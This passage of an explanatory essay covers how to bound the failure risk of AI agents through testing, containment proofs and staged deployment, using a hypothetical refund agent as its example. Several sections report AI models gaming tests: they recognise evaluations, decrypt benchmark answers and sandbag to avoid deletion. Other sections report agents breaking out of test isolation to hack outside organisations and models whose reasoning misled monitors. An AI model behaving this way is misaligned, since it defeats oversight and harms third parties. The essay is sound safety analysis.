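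The limit these results set varies by system. Butler and Finelli found that if a system has to act only once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to the aviation standard in 16 days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back after two decades and rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had read into their earlier work. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubts had moved to the test harness, which feeds the system its inputs, and the oracle, which decides whether each output is right.

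Software agents can be tested quickly. With enough rented computers, the retailer might run three million requests in a weekend, and if no failures appeared, the bound would fall to one in a million. But its staff could not check three million decisions by hand, so they would have to use another program as the oracle. The bound would then be only as reliable as that program's ability to recognise a wrongful refund.

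### Why repairs and backups do not close the gap

Engineers might repair the fault behind each failure and use a reliability-growth model to project the falling failure rate forward. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Frequent faults appear early, and the rare ones that remain take longer to find and improve the system less when repaired.

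Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program whose failure rate had dropped from 98 percent of inputs to fewer than one in 1,000 as its developers removed six bugs. To reach the aviation standard, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years even if the trend continued perfectly. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the only apparent way to rule this out is a long run without failures after the final repair, which returns to the original problem.

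Redundancy is sure to make failures much rarer only if the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one execution in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on about three executions in a trillion. At one execution per second, the chance of system failure in an hour is then about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, that chance could be anything up to about 1 percent.

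Experiments count against the assumption that systems fail independently. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that when two systems are reliable but not perfect, an input that makes one fail is more likely to make the other fail too. For example, a forged receipt could fool both the retailer's agent and a second AI model that reviews its refunds.

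Tests also cannot establish that software versions fail independently at the failure rates that matter. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a team that tested for a century would probably never see a joint failure. The team would then assume independence and underestimate the risk several hundredfold.

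### Conservative Bayesian inference

If tests alone cannot support a strong claim, an assessor needs other evidence, such as the developer's methods or the record of similar systems. Bayesian inference combines that evidence with test results, but before testing, the assessor must assign a probability to every range of possible failure rates. Few assessors could justify such a detailed prior distribution.

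With conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that many prior distributions fit such a partial statement. The method finds the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion after the tests. That distribution need not describe what the assessor thinks.

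Suppose the retailer's assessor is 75 percent sure that the agent fails on at most one request in 10,000, and will commit to nothing more. The claim to be supported is that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. The worst case places the 75 percent at exactly one in 10,000, the highest rate the stated belief permits. It places the other 25 percent just above one in 1,000, where the claim is false but the agent has the best possible chance of passing. After n clean tests, Bayes' rule gives

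confidence = 0.75 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.75 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.999ⁿ).

The assessor can be 88 percent confident after 1,000 tests and 98 percent after 3,000. These figures are for the worst case, so anyone who accepts the 75 percent and the independence of the tests must be at least this confident.

### How a clean record can lower confidence

The assessor may also doubt that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include this doubt in the calculation. Their model treats both the overall failure rate and the probability that one failure follows another as unknown. If a failure is more likely after another failure than it is overall, failures cluster and so do successes. In the extreme case, a system either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a failure rate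 of one in 1,000 then has a 99.9 percent chance of passing every test, however many are run.

Test results could be positively correlated if all the tests were unusually easy, or if the oracle never noticed a failure. Suppose the retailer's assessor gives such a correlation a 5 percent probability. In the worst case, that entire 5 percent falls on an agent whose failure rate is just above the acceptable limit and which either passes every test or fails every test. The 0.25 × 0.999ⁿ in the formula then becomes 0.05 × 0.999 + 0.20 × 0.999ⁿ, and the first term does not shrink with more tests.

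| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | With a 5% chance of correlation | With the same doubt, but 75% sure that the agent has no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 90% | 93% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 9% | 94% |

If test results might be correlated, confidence in the agent's reliability peaks at about 90 percent and then falls as failure-free tests accumulate. An agent that fails independently on one request in 10,000 has less than a 1 percent chance of passing 50,000 tests in a row. An unreliable agent whose tests all pass or all fail together has a 99.9 percent chance, so it better explains a clean run that long.

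The agent's failure rate could be far below one in 10,000, but the worst case ignores this possibility because the assessor made no commitment about such rates. Salako and Zhao prove that conservative confidence still eventually falls to zero even if the assessor specifies a complete, smooth distribution of failure rates, as long as there is some chance of positive correlation.

The last column shows the condition that prevents the fall. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the assessor can assign a nonzero probability to the system having no faults. A faultless system passes every test, so a long run without failures never lowers that probability. Confidence still levels off at 94 percent, because the tests cannot distinguish a faultless system from a faulty one that was given only easy tests.

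This belief is reasonable for the retailer's payment gate but hard to justify for the agent. Salako and Zhao don't expect self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning, to be free of faults. They find that a few failures while testing such systems can help, because a record containing both passes and failures rules out perfect clustering. Confidence can then grow towards certainty, although each failure greatly increases the testing required. If the failures are isolated, confidence can grow this way only if the assessor began with more confidence in the system than suspicion of positive correlation.

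The figure is a minimum, and its fall does not mean the system has become worse. An assessor can raise the figure with evidence against the pessimistic explanations, such as checks that the tests include hard cases and that the oracle catches known failures.

### Assumptions that AI systems break

A bound from the rule of three applies only to the mixture of requests in the tests. Suppose 100 of the retailer's 10,000 tests included a photograph of damaged goods. The bound for those requests is 3 in 100, not 3 in 10,000. If customers learn that photographs speed up refunds and start including them in a third of all requests, the agent could fail on about 1 percent of requests, more than thirty times the original bound. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that engineers had no method for converting a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. Users of a general-purpose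 model can change its environment every day by finding new uses for it.

Fraudsters make the failure rate harder to estimate because they don't choose their messages at random. If one possible message in a billion gets an undeserved refund, 10,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it. A fraudster who finds it can send it every day and pass it on to others. The failure rate in use then depends on how many people know the message, which no sample of past requests can reveal.

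Developers look for such messages by paying experts to attack their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for Fable 5.1. This is also a failure-free result, but the 3/n bound does not apply because the attackers were not drawing messages from a fixed population. The result's value depends on how the attackers' skill and effort compare with those of later attackers.

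AI models also change, and test results strictly apply only to the version tested. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their statistical model of correlated tests cannot represent software updates. A conventional update may alter a few lines that an engineer can inspect, whereas further training can alter an AI model's behaviour anywhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the evaluation group METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2, and that this version was better at AI research than the released one. If the early version could not do some piece of research, the released one probably can't either, but good behaviour in the early version is not much evidence that the released one will behave well.

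A developer might cite a series of safe predecessors as evidence that a new model is safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence such a record justifies for someone who starts with no opinion. After n successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe models in a row, there would still be a one in seven chance that the sixth is unsafe, even assuming it resembles the other five.

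Finally, companies often test one agent and then deploy many. If 1,000 agents each have a 3 in 10,000 chance of failing at a task, and they fail independently, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one fails. Agents working together can also fail in ways that no single agent would. One agent might write "customer verified" after matching an email address, and a second might take the note to mean someone had approved the refund. Each could have passed every test on its own. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), about a test of finding obscure information on the web, reports contamination between agents and a problem that was worse when several agents worked together.

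### Models that recognise a test

In the same study, Anthropic found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was being tested on and decrypted the answers. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, can therefore make a model look more capable than it is. The greater safety concern is that a model may behave better in a test than in use, even when the requests are identical.

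Models do not always reveal that they know they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites government tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Opus 4.6's predecessor identified fewer evaluations and disclosed its awareness more often.

By late 2026, evaluation awareness was affecting a large share of tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In nearly every case in a UK government test, an early version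 of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports increased signs of evaluation awareness.

Suppose the refund agent recognises 80 percent of the retailer's 10,000 tests and takes special care in them. Only the other 2,000 are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves, so the rule-of-three bound rises from 3 to 15 in 10,000. That bound still assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical of real requests. If the agent recognises every test, the clean record gives no bound. This is the perfect correlation that Salako and Zhao allow for, since the artificial look of the tests explains every pass.

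Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models acted covertly and harmfully more often when researchers suppressed this awareness, and less often when researchers strengthened it. Apollo Research (2026), where Hobbhahn works, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in every evaluation and act differently after release. Apollo argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, because its outputs and written reasoning will not reveal awareness that it leaves unstated.

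### Tests of inability and tests of disposition

How much evaluation awareness matters depends on the claim being tested. An assessor may want to show that a model cannot do something even when it tries, such as design a dangerous virus (a test of inability), or that it will not do something it can do, such as refund a customer who merely insists (a test of disposition). Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of disposition, because a model that is able to misbehave can behave well when it detects a test and misbehave later, a risk that does not arise if the model lacks the ability.

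A test of inability also doesn't need a representative sample of requests. The assessor tries to get the model's best performance, and one clear success refutes the claim that the model can't do the task. Repeated failures support that claim only if the model was really trying and the assessor gave it a fair chance to succeed.

A model may fail a test on purpose. IAPS describes one that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. A failing score from such a model is evidence of how it is disposed to act rather than evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

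Weak elicitation is a more ordinary problem. Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on average once in 200 attempts. An assessor who allows 20 attempts has a 90 percent chance of seeing only failures, while a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success. With better tools, that user may need far fewer attempts.

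Anthropic's biology trials of Mythos 5.2 show how hard such results can be to interpret. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, graders had never scored a report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams using the model also had significant operational problems with particular products and tools, and the model did not necessarily cause them. Some of the low scores may therefore be due to the tools, and better software could raise them without any change to the model. In its card for the earlier Mythos 5.1, Anthropic likewise concludes that the model cannot replace rare expert talent in developing novel weapons, but holds this judgement "with some uncertainty".

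### What failures reveal, and how to measure realism

These difficulties mostly concern tests that a model passes. Failures are easier to interpret, because a single confirmed failure refutes the claim that a model never does something, even if the model suspected it was being tested. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (July 2026) from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model's failure to solve it therefore showed nothing about its ability. But the model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, and it told AISI something about the model's disposition that a clean result would not have shown.

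Failures can also change a company's assessment of risk. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the failures testers find probably understate the problem. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. AISI estimated how many by running the monitor on cheating that people had already identified.

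Researchers can also measure how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, by running the same test with and without a clue that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that tempts models to cheat, adding one line that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. A company that ran only the labelled version would have measured a cheating rate for the new model about a fifth of its rate without the label.

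The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They still show that the size of the effect can be measured. cheema wants Anthropic to report it, since the share of transcripts with signs of awareness does not measure how much worse the model would have behaved without that awareness. The ideal is evaluation invariance, where a model acts the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Such a model could recognise every test without making the results misleading.

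In this kind of comparison, a model may suspect a test even without the added line. If suspicion improves its behaviour, it could cheat more often in real use than in either version of the test. Testers can get a closer estimate by replaying real requests, or by watching the model with a limited number of real users in a staged release. They would also have to check that the model cannot tell replayed requests from live ones.

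## What evidence of containment can establish

The retailer's payment gate enforces the daily cap whether or not the agent suspects a test. Containment is attractive because it gives an assessor less need to find out what the system is inclined to do. But assessors also need evidence that the limits work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders, or tried to, during cybersecurity tests.

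### The parts of a containment claim

To be checkable, a claim that an AI system is contained must specify the boundary between the system and whatever needs protection, the channels through which the system may affect the other side, and a limit on the harm it can do through them. It must also specify how strong a system the boundary can hold, counting the system's skill, tools, running time and any help from people or other agents. The full claim is that no system of that strength can affect anything beyond the boundary except through the permitted channels, or do more than the stated harm through them.

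| Part of the claim | Refund agent (refunds only) | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Between the agent and the company's bank account | Between the model's servers and everything else |
| Permitted channels | Refund requests, which go to the gate | Text that users read |
| Greatest harm through them | $20,000 a day | Unknown |
| Assumed strength | Cannot alter the gate or find another route to the bank | Cannot break out of the servers |

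The retailer can make this claim even if nobody understands the agent, because the proof of the cap holds for any agent. The agent's strength matters only in the last row, because a strong agent might rewrite the gate's program or find a forgotten password for the bank, while a weak one can't.

The claim does not rule out harm through a permitted channel. The retailer's agent also answers questions. Suppose a customer asks whether a heater with a scorched cord is safe to use until the replacement arrives, the agent says yes, and the house burns down. The agent has paid out no money and accessed nothing off limits. Similarly, a chatbot can give someone working instructions for making a toxin without leaving its servers.

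The company could cap the length of replies, as the gate caps refunds, but this would achieve little because dangerous advice can be shorter than good advice. A filter could block harmful replies, but the claim would depend on the filter recognising harm. The company could instead let the agent choose among twenty replies written by its staff. The staff would then know the worst thing the agent can send, but the agent might still send the wrong reply, and customers would find the agent much less useful.

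### Confinement and non-interference

Computer scientists first studied this problem as one of keeping secrets. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program doesn't pass it on. The program might write the data to a file the program's owner can read, or hide it in a legitimate message, such as the bill for its services. It might also use what Lampson called a covert channel, something nobody intended to carry information, such as how busy the program keeps the machine.

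Even a narrow channel can leak sensitive information. If the program may charge any whole number of cents from 0 to 1,023, each bill can carry ten bits, so two bills are enough to leak a four-digit PIN. A covert channel of one bit per second can send a 128-bit encryption key in just over two minutes.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, which bars the program from calling any other program. Under a looser rule, the program may call others, but the customer must either trust or confine each one. The customer must also be able to control what the program puts into its bills and covert channels, for example by insisting on a fixed price.

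Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave isolation an exact definition in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see. To check this, take any sequence of actions w by all the users, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the first group's actions. Non-interference requires that, for every w and every observer v in the second group,

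what v sees after w = what v sees after purge(w).

Suppose the refund agent shares a server with the payroll department, and a clerk can ask how much disk space is free. If the answer is 100 gigabytes when the agent has saved no files and 90 when it has saved some, the agent interferes with payroll. It could send the clerk a message by filling and emptying the disk. If the agent and payroll each have a fixed allowance of disk space and can see only their own, the clerk gets the same answer whether or not the agent has saved files. A proof of non-interference has to show that, for every sequence of actions, what the agent does makes no difference to what payroll sees. This is usually done by induction, as in the proof of the refund cap.

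Taken literally, the definition would stop the agent from affecting the bank at all, which is too strict for the retailer. Later versions permit influence through a named intermediary, such as the gate. Meeting one of these versions can establish that the agent affects the bank only through the gate, but not that the gate lets the right things through.

A proof of isolation also covers only what its model of the machine includes. If the model leaves out how long a reply takes, a program that signals by replying quickly or slowly still satisfies the theorem. The confidentiality proof for the seL4 kernel excludes such timing channels. These channels are a practical concern. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, disclosed in 2018, used timing effects in ordinary processors to read memory that the software was supposed to keep separate.

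Engineers can therefore prove that the gate's arithmetic is correct, that a kernel enforces separation, and that a given set of firewall rules leaves no route to the internet. The undecidability result of Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't rule out these proofs about the boundary, because none of them has to predict whether the AI would do harm. But engineers can't prove that the list of channels is complete, that the rules on the actual machine match the ones they analysed, or that nobody will talk an employee into opening a connection.

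Interest in such proofs is growing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank the field's priorities. Provable mechanisms to stop specific dangerous actions, such as an AI copying itself or its data out of a system, ranked ninth for importance. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a start-up that could profit from this recommendation.

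### How engineers test a reactor's containment

Nuclear engineers measure physical containment. A water-cooled power reactor stands inside an almost airtight structure that should hold in radioactive steam if a pipe breaks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix J to Part 50* (2011) prescribes how to test the structure.

Engineers calculate the peak pressure in the "design basis accident", the accident that the containment structure must withstand. The plant's licence sets the highest permitted leak rate at that pressure, as a percentage of the air inside per 24 hours. At one US plant the limit is 0.1 percent a day at 47 pounds per square inch above normal air pressure. For the test, operators shut the reactor down, pump in air, let conditions settle for about four hours and measure the loss. The plant passes if the leak rate is less than three quarters of the limit, or 0.075 percent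 a day. If the structure held 100 tonnes of air, it would have to lose less than 75 kilograms a day to pass.

Several rules help prevent a misleading result. Operators may not make repairs between the inspection and the test, so they test the structure as it is. They must close the valves in the normal way, without tightening them afterwards. A supplementary test checks the measurement, often by adding a leak of known size, and the two results must agree to within a quarter of the permitted leak rate. Operators must retest the affected area after any major modification.

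Operators test the openings most often. They must test valves and seals at least every two years and air locks every six months. If someone opens an air lock while containment is required, they must test it again within three days. The 2011 rules required three tests of the whole structure every ten years, and the current text of *Appendix J to Part 50* ties them to the plant's inspection schedule.

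A second option in the rules lets plants with good records test less often. Around 2001, many operators asked for a one-time extension of the test interval to 15 years, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) prepared a method to assess the risk of making the 15-year interval permanent. An earlier assessment had found an "imperceptible" increase in risk for intervals of up to 20 years.

The increase is so small partly because the leakage that the test measures contributes little to the total danger. Raising the permitted leak rate tenfold would barely change the estimated radiation dose to the public, because most of that dose comes from severe accidents in which the structure breaks or steam bypasses it. A passed test supports a precise claim about leakage up to the calculated pressure but gives no figure for what happens above it.

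In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power and cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Pressure inside the first reactor's containment rose to more than one and a half times its design value, and hydrogen escaped from the containments into the surrounding buildings and exploded. This would still have happened if every earlier leak test had been accurate, because the tests were valid only for accidents within the design limits. The assumption that an accident would stay within those limits depended on an estimate of how high a tsunami could be. The containments still held back much of the radioactive material, so a barrier can reduce harm even when it doesn't perform as claimed.

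### Steam does not search for the leak

Steam pushes on every part of a wall and cannot search for weak points. At a given pressure and temperature, it will behave the same in 20 years as it does today, so a good record can justify longer intervals between leak tests. A capable AI agent can examine its surroundings, try different approaches and remember what worked, and next year's agent will probably be better at this. Evidence about an AI boundary can therefore become outdated even if nobody changes the boundary.

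The reactor rules allow some tests at reduced pressure, but no lower than half the calculated peak. Before relying on these tests, operators must measure the leak rate at both the reduced and peak pressures to learn how the two rates are related. Nobody has a comparable way to use a result from a weaker AI model to predict the result for a stronger one.

Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent runs without escaping its test environment. By the rule of three, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that its chance of escape is below one in 1,000 per run. If the next model escapes k times as often, its bound is k times as high, or 5 percent when k is 50. But nobody knows k before testing the new model. And if the old model could never have found a flaw that the new model can, the old model's escape rate was zero, so no value of k gives the new model's rate.

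AISI's *Incident Report* describes evidence that became outdated in this way. AISI had judged that the risk of giving agents internet access during tests was acceptable for earlier generations of models, but it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

The retailer's proof about the gate's arithmetic remains valid, but the assumption that no agent can get around the gate can become false. The company should recheck that assumption whenever it installs a stronger model, adds a tool, lets the agent work for longer or allows it to communicate with other agents, even if the last check was recent.

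### The breaches of summer 2026

The four disclosures concern different parts of a containment claim. In one, controls were in place but were too weak to contain the models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

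In two other cases, the boundary was missing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems from test environments that were supposed to have no internet connection. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a Meta model similarly gained access to another company's systems after Irregular, an outside evaluator, mistakenly left a test environment connected.

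At AISI, agents took harmful actions against real people and organisations through a channel that the owners had opened, as with the retailer's gift cards. Here the channel was an internet connection that AISI had deliberately given the agents. The claim that they would stay inside their test environment remained true, and AISI found no sign that any had tried to break out. AISI found no resulting real-world damage, but in several cases it credits alert people more than any technical barrier for preventing it.

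A simple connection check before each run would have revealed the open connections in the Anthropic and Meta cases. It would probably have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, where the isolation was in place until the models defeated it. At AISI, it would have confirmed that the connection was working as intended.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all running the models with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do, so the breaches show how much these tests depended on containment rather than how often released products behave this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

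### Three cases in 141,006 runs

Of these disclosures, only Anthropic's gives a count of runs large enough to suggest a low rate of incidents. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, or 2.1 per 100,000 runs.

For an upper bound, let m be the expected number of incidents in that many runs. If incidents are rare and independent, the chance of seeing three or fewer is

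e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6).

This falls to 5 percent when m is about 7.75. Dividing 7.75 by 141,006 gives a 95 percent upper bound of 5.5 per 100,000 runs. The arithmetic is correct, but the bound is much less informative than its precision suggests.

The rate depends on what one counts. The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one test attacked the same organisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident and a far larger search.

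| Count | Out of | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | 141,006 runs | 2.1 |
| Runs involved in those incidents | 141,006 runs | 4.3 |
| Anthropic's four incidents | 481 million transcripts | 0.0008 |
| AISI runs with unsanctioned actions | 122 runs | 8,200 |

The third rate is about 2,600 times lower than the first, although Anthropic had found one more incident. The rate fell because the larger search included many transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking, so the drop is not evidence of greater safety.

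**Undetected cases.** The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. The company also could not count on the affected organisations to report such cases. When it disclosed the first three incidents, the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. If the first search caught only half of all incidents, the upper bound doubles to 11 per 100,000.

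The larger search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is some evidence that it works, but a search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all four. Known incidents are also probably easier to find than unknown ones. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first pass had flagged. Anthropic also tested a separate set of monitors, which missed one of the known incidents because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

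The bound assumes that all 141,006 runs carried the same risk. But they involved different models and tasks, and the incidents occurred in unusually long runs, with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Suppose that only 1,000 of the runs combined an open connection with a capable model and a very hard task, and that all three incidents came from these. The rate for such runs would be 0.3 percent, with an upper bound of nearly 0.8 percent. The average across all runs would greatly understate the risk for a company planning more runs of that kind.

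It helps to split the probability in two:

P(breach) = P(the way out is open) × P(the model uses it, if it is open).

A low overall rate may only mean that the models rarely had a way out. In a simulated test where a misconfigured task had no legitimate solution, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far such simulations predict real behaviour. But in AISI's real tests, where the connection was open in every run, the rate was almost 4,000 times Anthropic's. The two sets of tests used different tasks and a different mix of models, so the connection may not explain the whole gap.

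All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, and an Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same" problem. The breaches were therefore not independent, and it may be better to count configurations than runs. Suppose the 141,006 runs had used 50 separately configured groups of environments, and one group was faulty. The failure rate would be one in 50, with an upper bound of about 9 percent. More runs in the same 50 groups would not lower that bound.

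A shared cause also makes the old rate a poor guide to the future rate. Once Irregular had corrected the fault, the rate should have dropped, but the earlier runs can't show by how much. A new fault in a widely used test environment could affect several developers at once.

A scan that finds no incidents has the same weaknesses. METR (2026) announced on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. To put an upper bound on the rate of such incidents, we would need to know how many runs METR scanned and what share of incidents the scan would have caught.

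Anthropic has since asked its outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses and try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. This tests the isolation more fully, because the model trying to escape is the one that the isolation has to contain. The testers must still make sure that the model is really trying, since a model that holds back would make weak isolation look sound.

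## What limited and staged use can establish

Containment limits what a system can reach. An operator can also limit how much, where and for how long the system operates, so that an unknown fault can do only limited harm. This is called bounded exposure. The retailer, for example, might give its agent 1,000 requests from one branch and review every decision before extending it to other branches. The assessor can then make a narrower claim. To support opening a second branch, the assessor needs to claim only that the next few thousand requests will probably pass without a mishap, not that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 across everything the agent will ever do.

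### The next m demands

Engineers often start a new system on a small scale and expand it if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much expansion a clean record justifies. The paper calls the process "confidence bootstrapping" because some initial confidence permits limited use, and if that goes well, the added confidence permits more.

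Let p be the assessor's probability, before any use, that the system has no relevant fault and so never causes a mishap. If it does have a fault, it causes a mishap on each demand with some unknown probability q. As in the formula that combined the perfectionist and statistical views, where p and q had each other's meanings, the chance of n clean demands is p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of n + m clean demands has the same form. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m more clean demands after n:

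P(m more | n clean) = [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ].

The assessor doesn't know q, so uses the value that gives the lowest result, as in other conservative Bayesian inference. If q is large, the system would almost certainly have failed already, and if q is tiny, it will almost certainly survive the next m demands too, so the worst value lies in between. Spreading the doubt over several values of q could not give a lower result, because it would be a weighted average of the results for each value.

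Suppose p is 0.9 and the system has met 1,000 demands without a mishap. For the next 1,000, the worst q is about one in 1,400. A system that bad has a 49 percent chance of passing 1,000 demands and a 24 percent chance of passing 2,000, so the guarantee is

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487) = 0.974.

The assessor can therefore be at least 97.4 percent confident that the next 1,000 demands will pass without a mishap. For the next 10,000, the worst-case q is about one in 4,000, and the minimum confidence falls to 92.7 percent. For the next million it is 90.1 percent, barely above the assessor's initial confidence.

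The same record supports a much weaker claim without the prior belief. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no opinion about the failure rate could claim only a 50 percent chance of no failures in the next 1,000 demands, and about a 9 percent chance of none in the next 10,000.

When the numbers of past and future demands are large, only the ratio of future to past demands matters. The table, from Bishop and colleagues, gives the prior probability of no fault that an assessor needs to reach each level of confidence.

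| Future demands as a multiple of past ones | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who starts from even odds can become 95 percent confident that the system will meet a fifth as many further demands as it has already met. To be that confident about a hundred times as many demands as it has already met, the assessor must have been almost 95 percent confident before the first one.

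The retailer can reasonably be 90 percent sure that its payment gate has no fault, but not that the agent has none. For complex systems, Bishop and colleagues replace the belief that there is no fault with a belief that the failure rate is no higher than some very low figure. This weaker belief limits what a record of clean operation can establish. Suppose the retailer is 90 percent sure that the agent fails on at most one request in 100,000. However many clean months it observes, the probability of no failure that it can guarantee won't exceed 97 percent for the next month's 3,000 requests, or 70 percent for the next year's 36,000. To guarantee more, the retailer needs other evidence that the failure rate is lower still.

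A single mishap also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault. This is appropriate for a mining truck on a closed site, which should never cause an accident. But a car that causes one serious accident per 100 million kilometres may be acceptable, and it has a 50% chance of causing one in its first 70 million. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for the early use of such cars, before even an acceptably safe one is likely to have caused an accident.

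### The confidence horizon

The confidence horizon is the amount of future use for which confidence stays above the required level. If an assessor requires 95 percent confidence and starts out 92 percent sure that there is no fault, the horizon is five times the past use. A fixed fleet of vehicles that has run for a year without a mishap can then run for another five years at that confidence level.

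A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner than one of constant size. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet's total mileage grows with the square of time. The horizon covers another five times the mileage driven so far, so the fleet reaches it when its total mileage is six times the present figure. By then it will have been running √6, or about 2.45, times as long as it has now. After one clean year, the horizon is another year and five months. After five clean years, it is 7.2 years, or 5.8 if the maker then doubles production.

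Bishop and colleagues show how a maker can manage this by adding vehicles slowly at first. In one example, five vehicles complete a two-year pilot without a mishap. The horizon would be another ten years for those five alone, but only ten months if the factory begins to add ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months. The slower start gives the maker more time to collect new evidence before the earlier evidence stops covering the fleet.

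A car maker has to build every car, but an AI company can deploy many more copies of an agent in an afternoon. If the retailer's agent handles 3,000 requests without a mishap in a one-month pilot and the horizon is five times that, the horizon is 15,000 requests. The agent would reach it in five months at the pilot's pace, but in three days at 150,000 requests a month.

### What the driverless-car record supports

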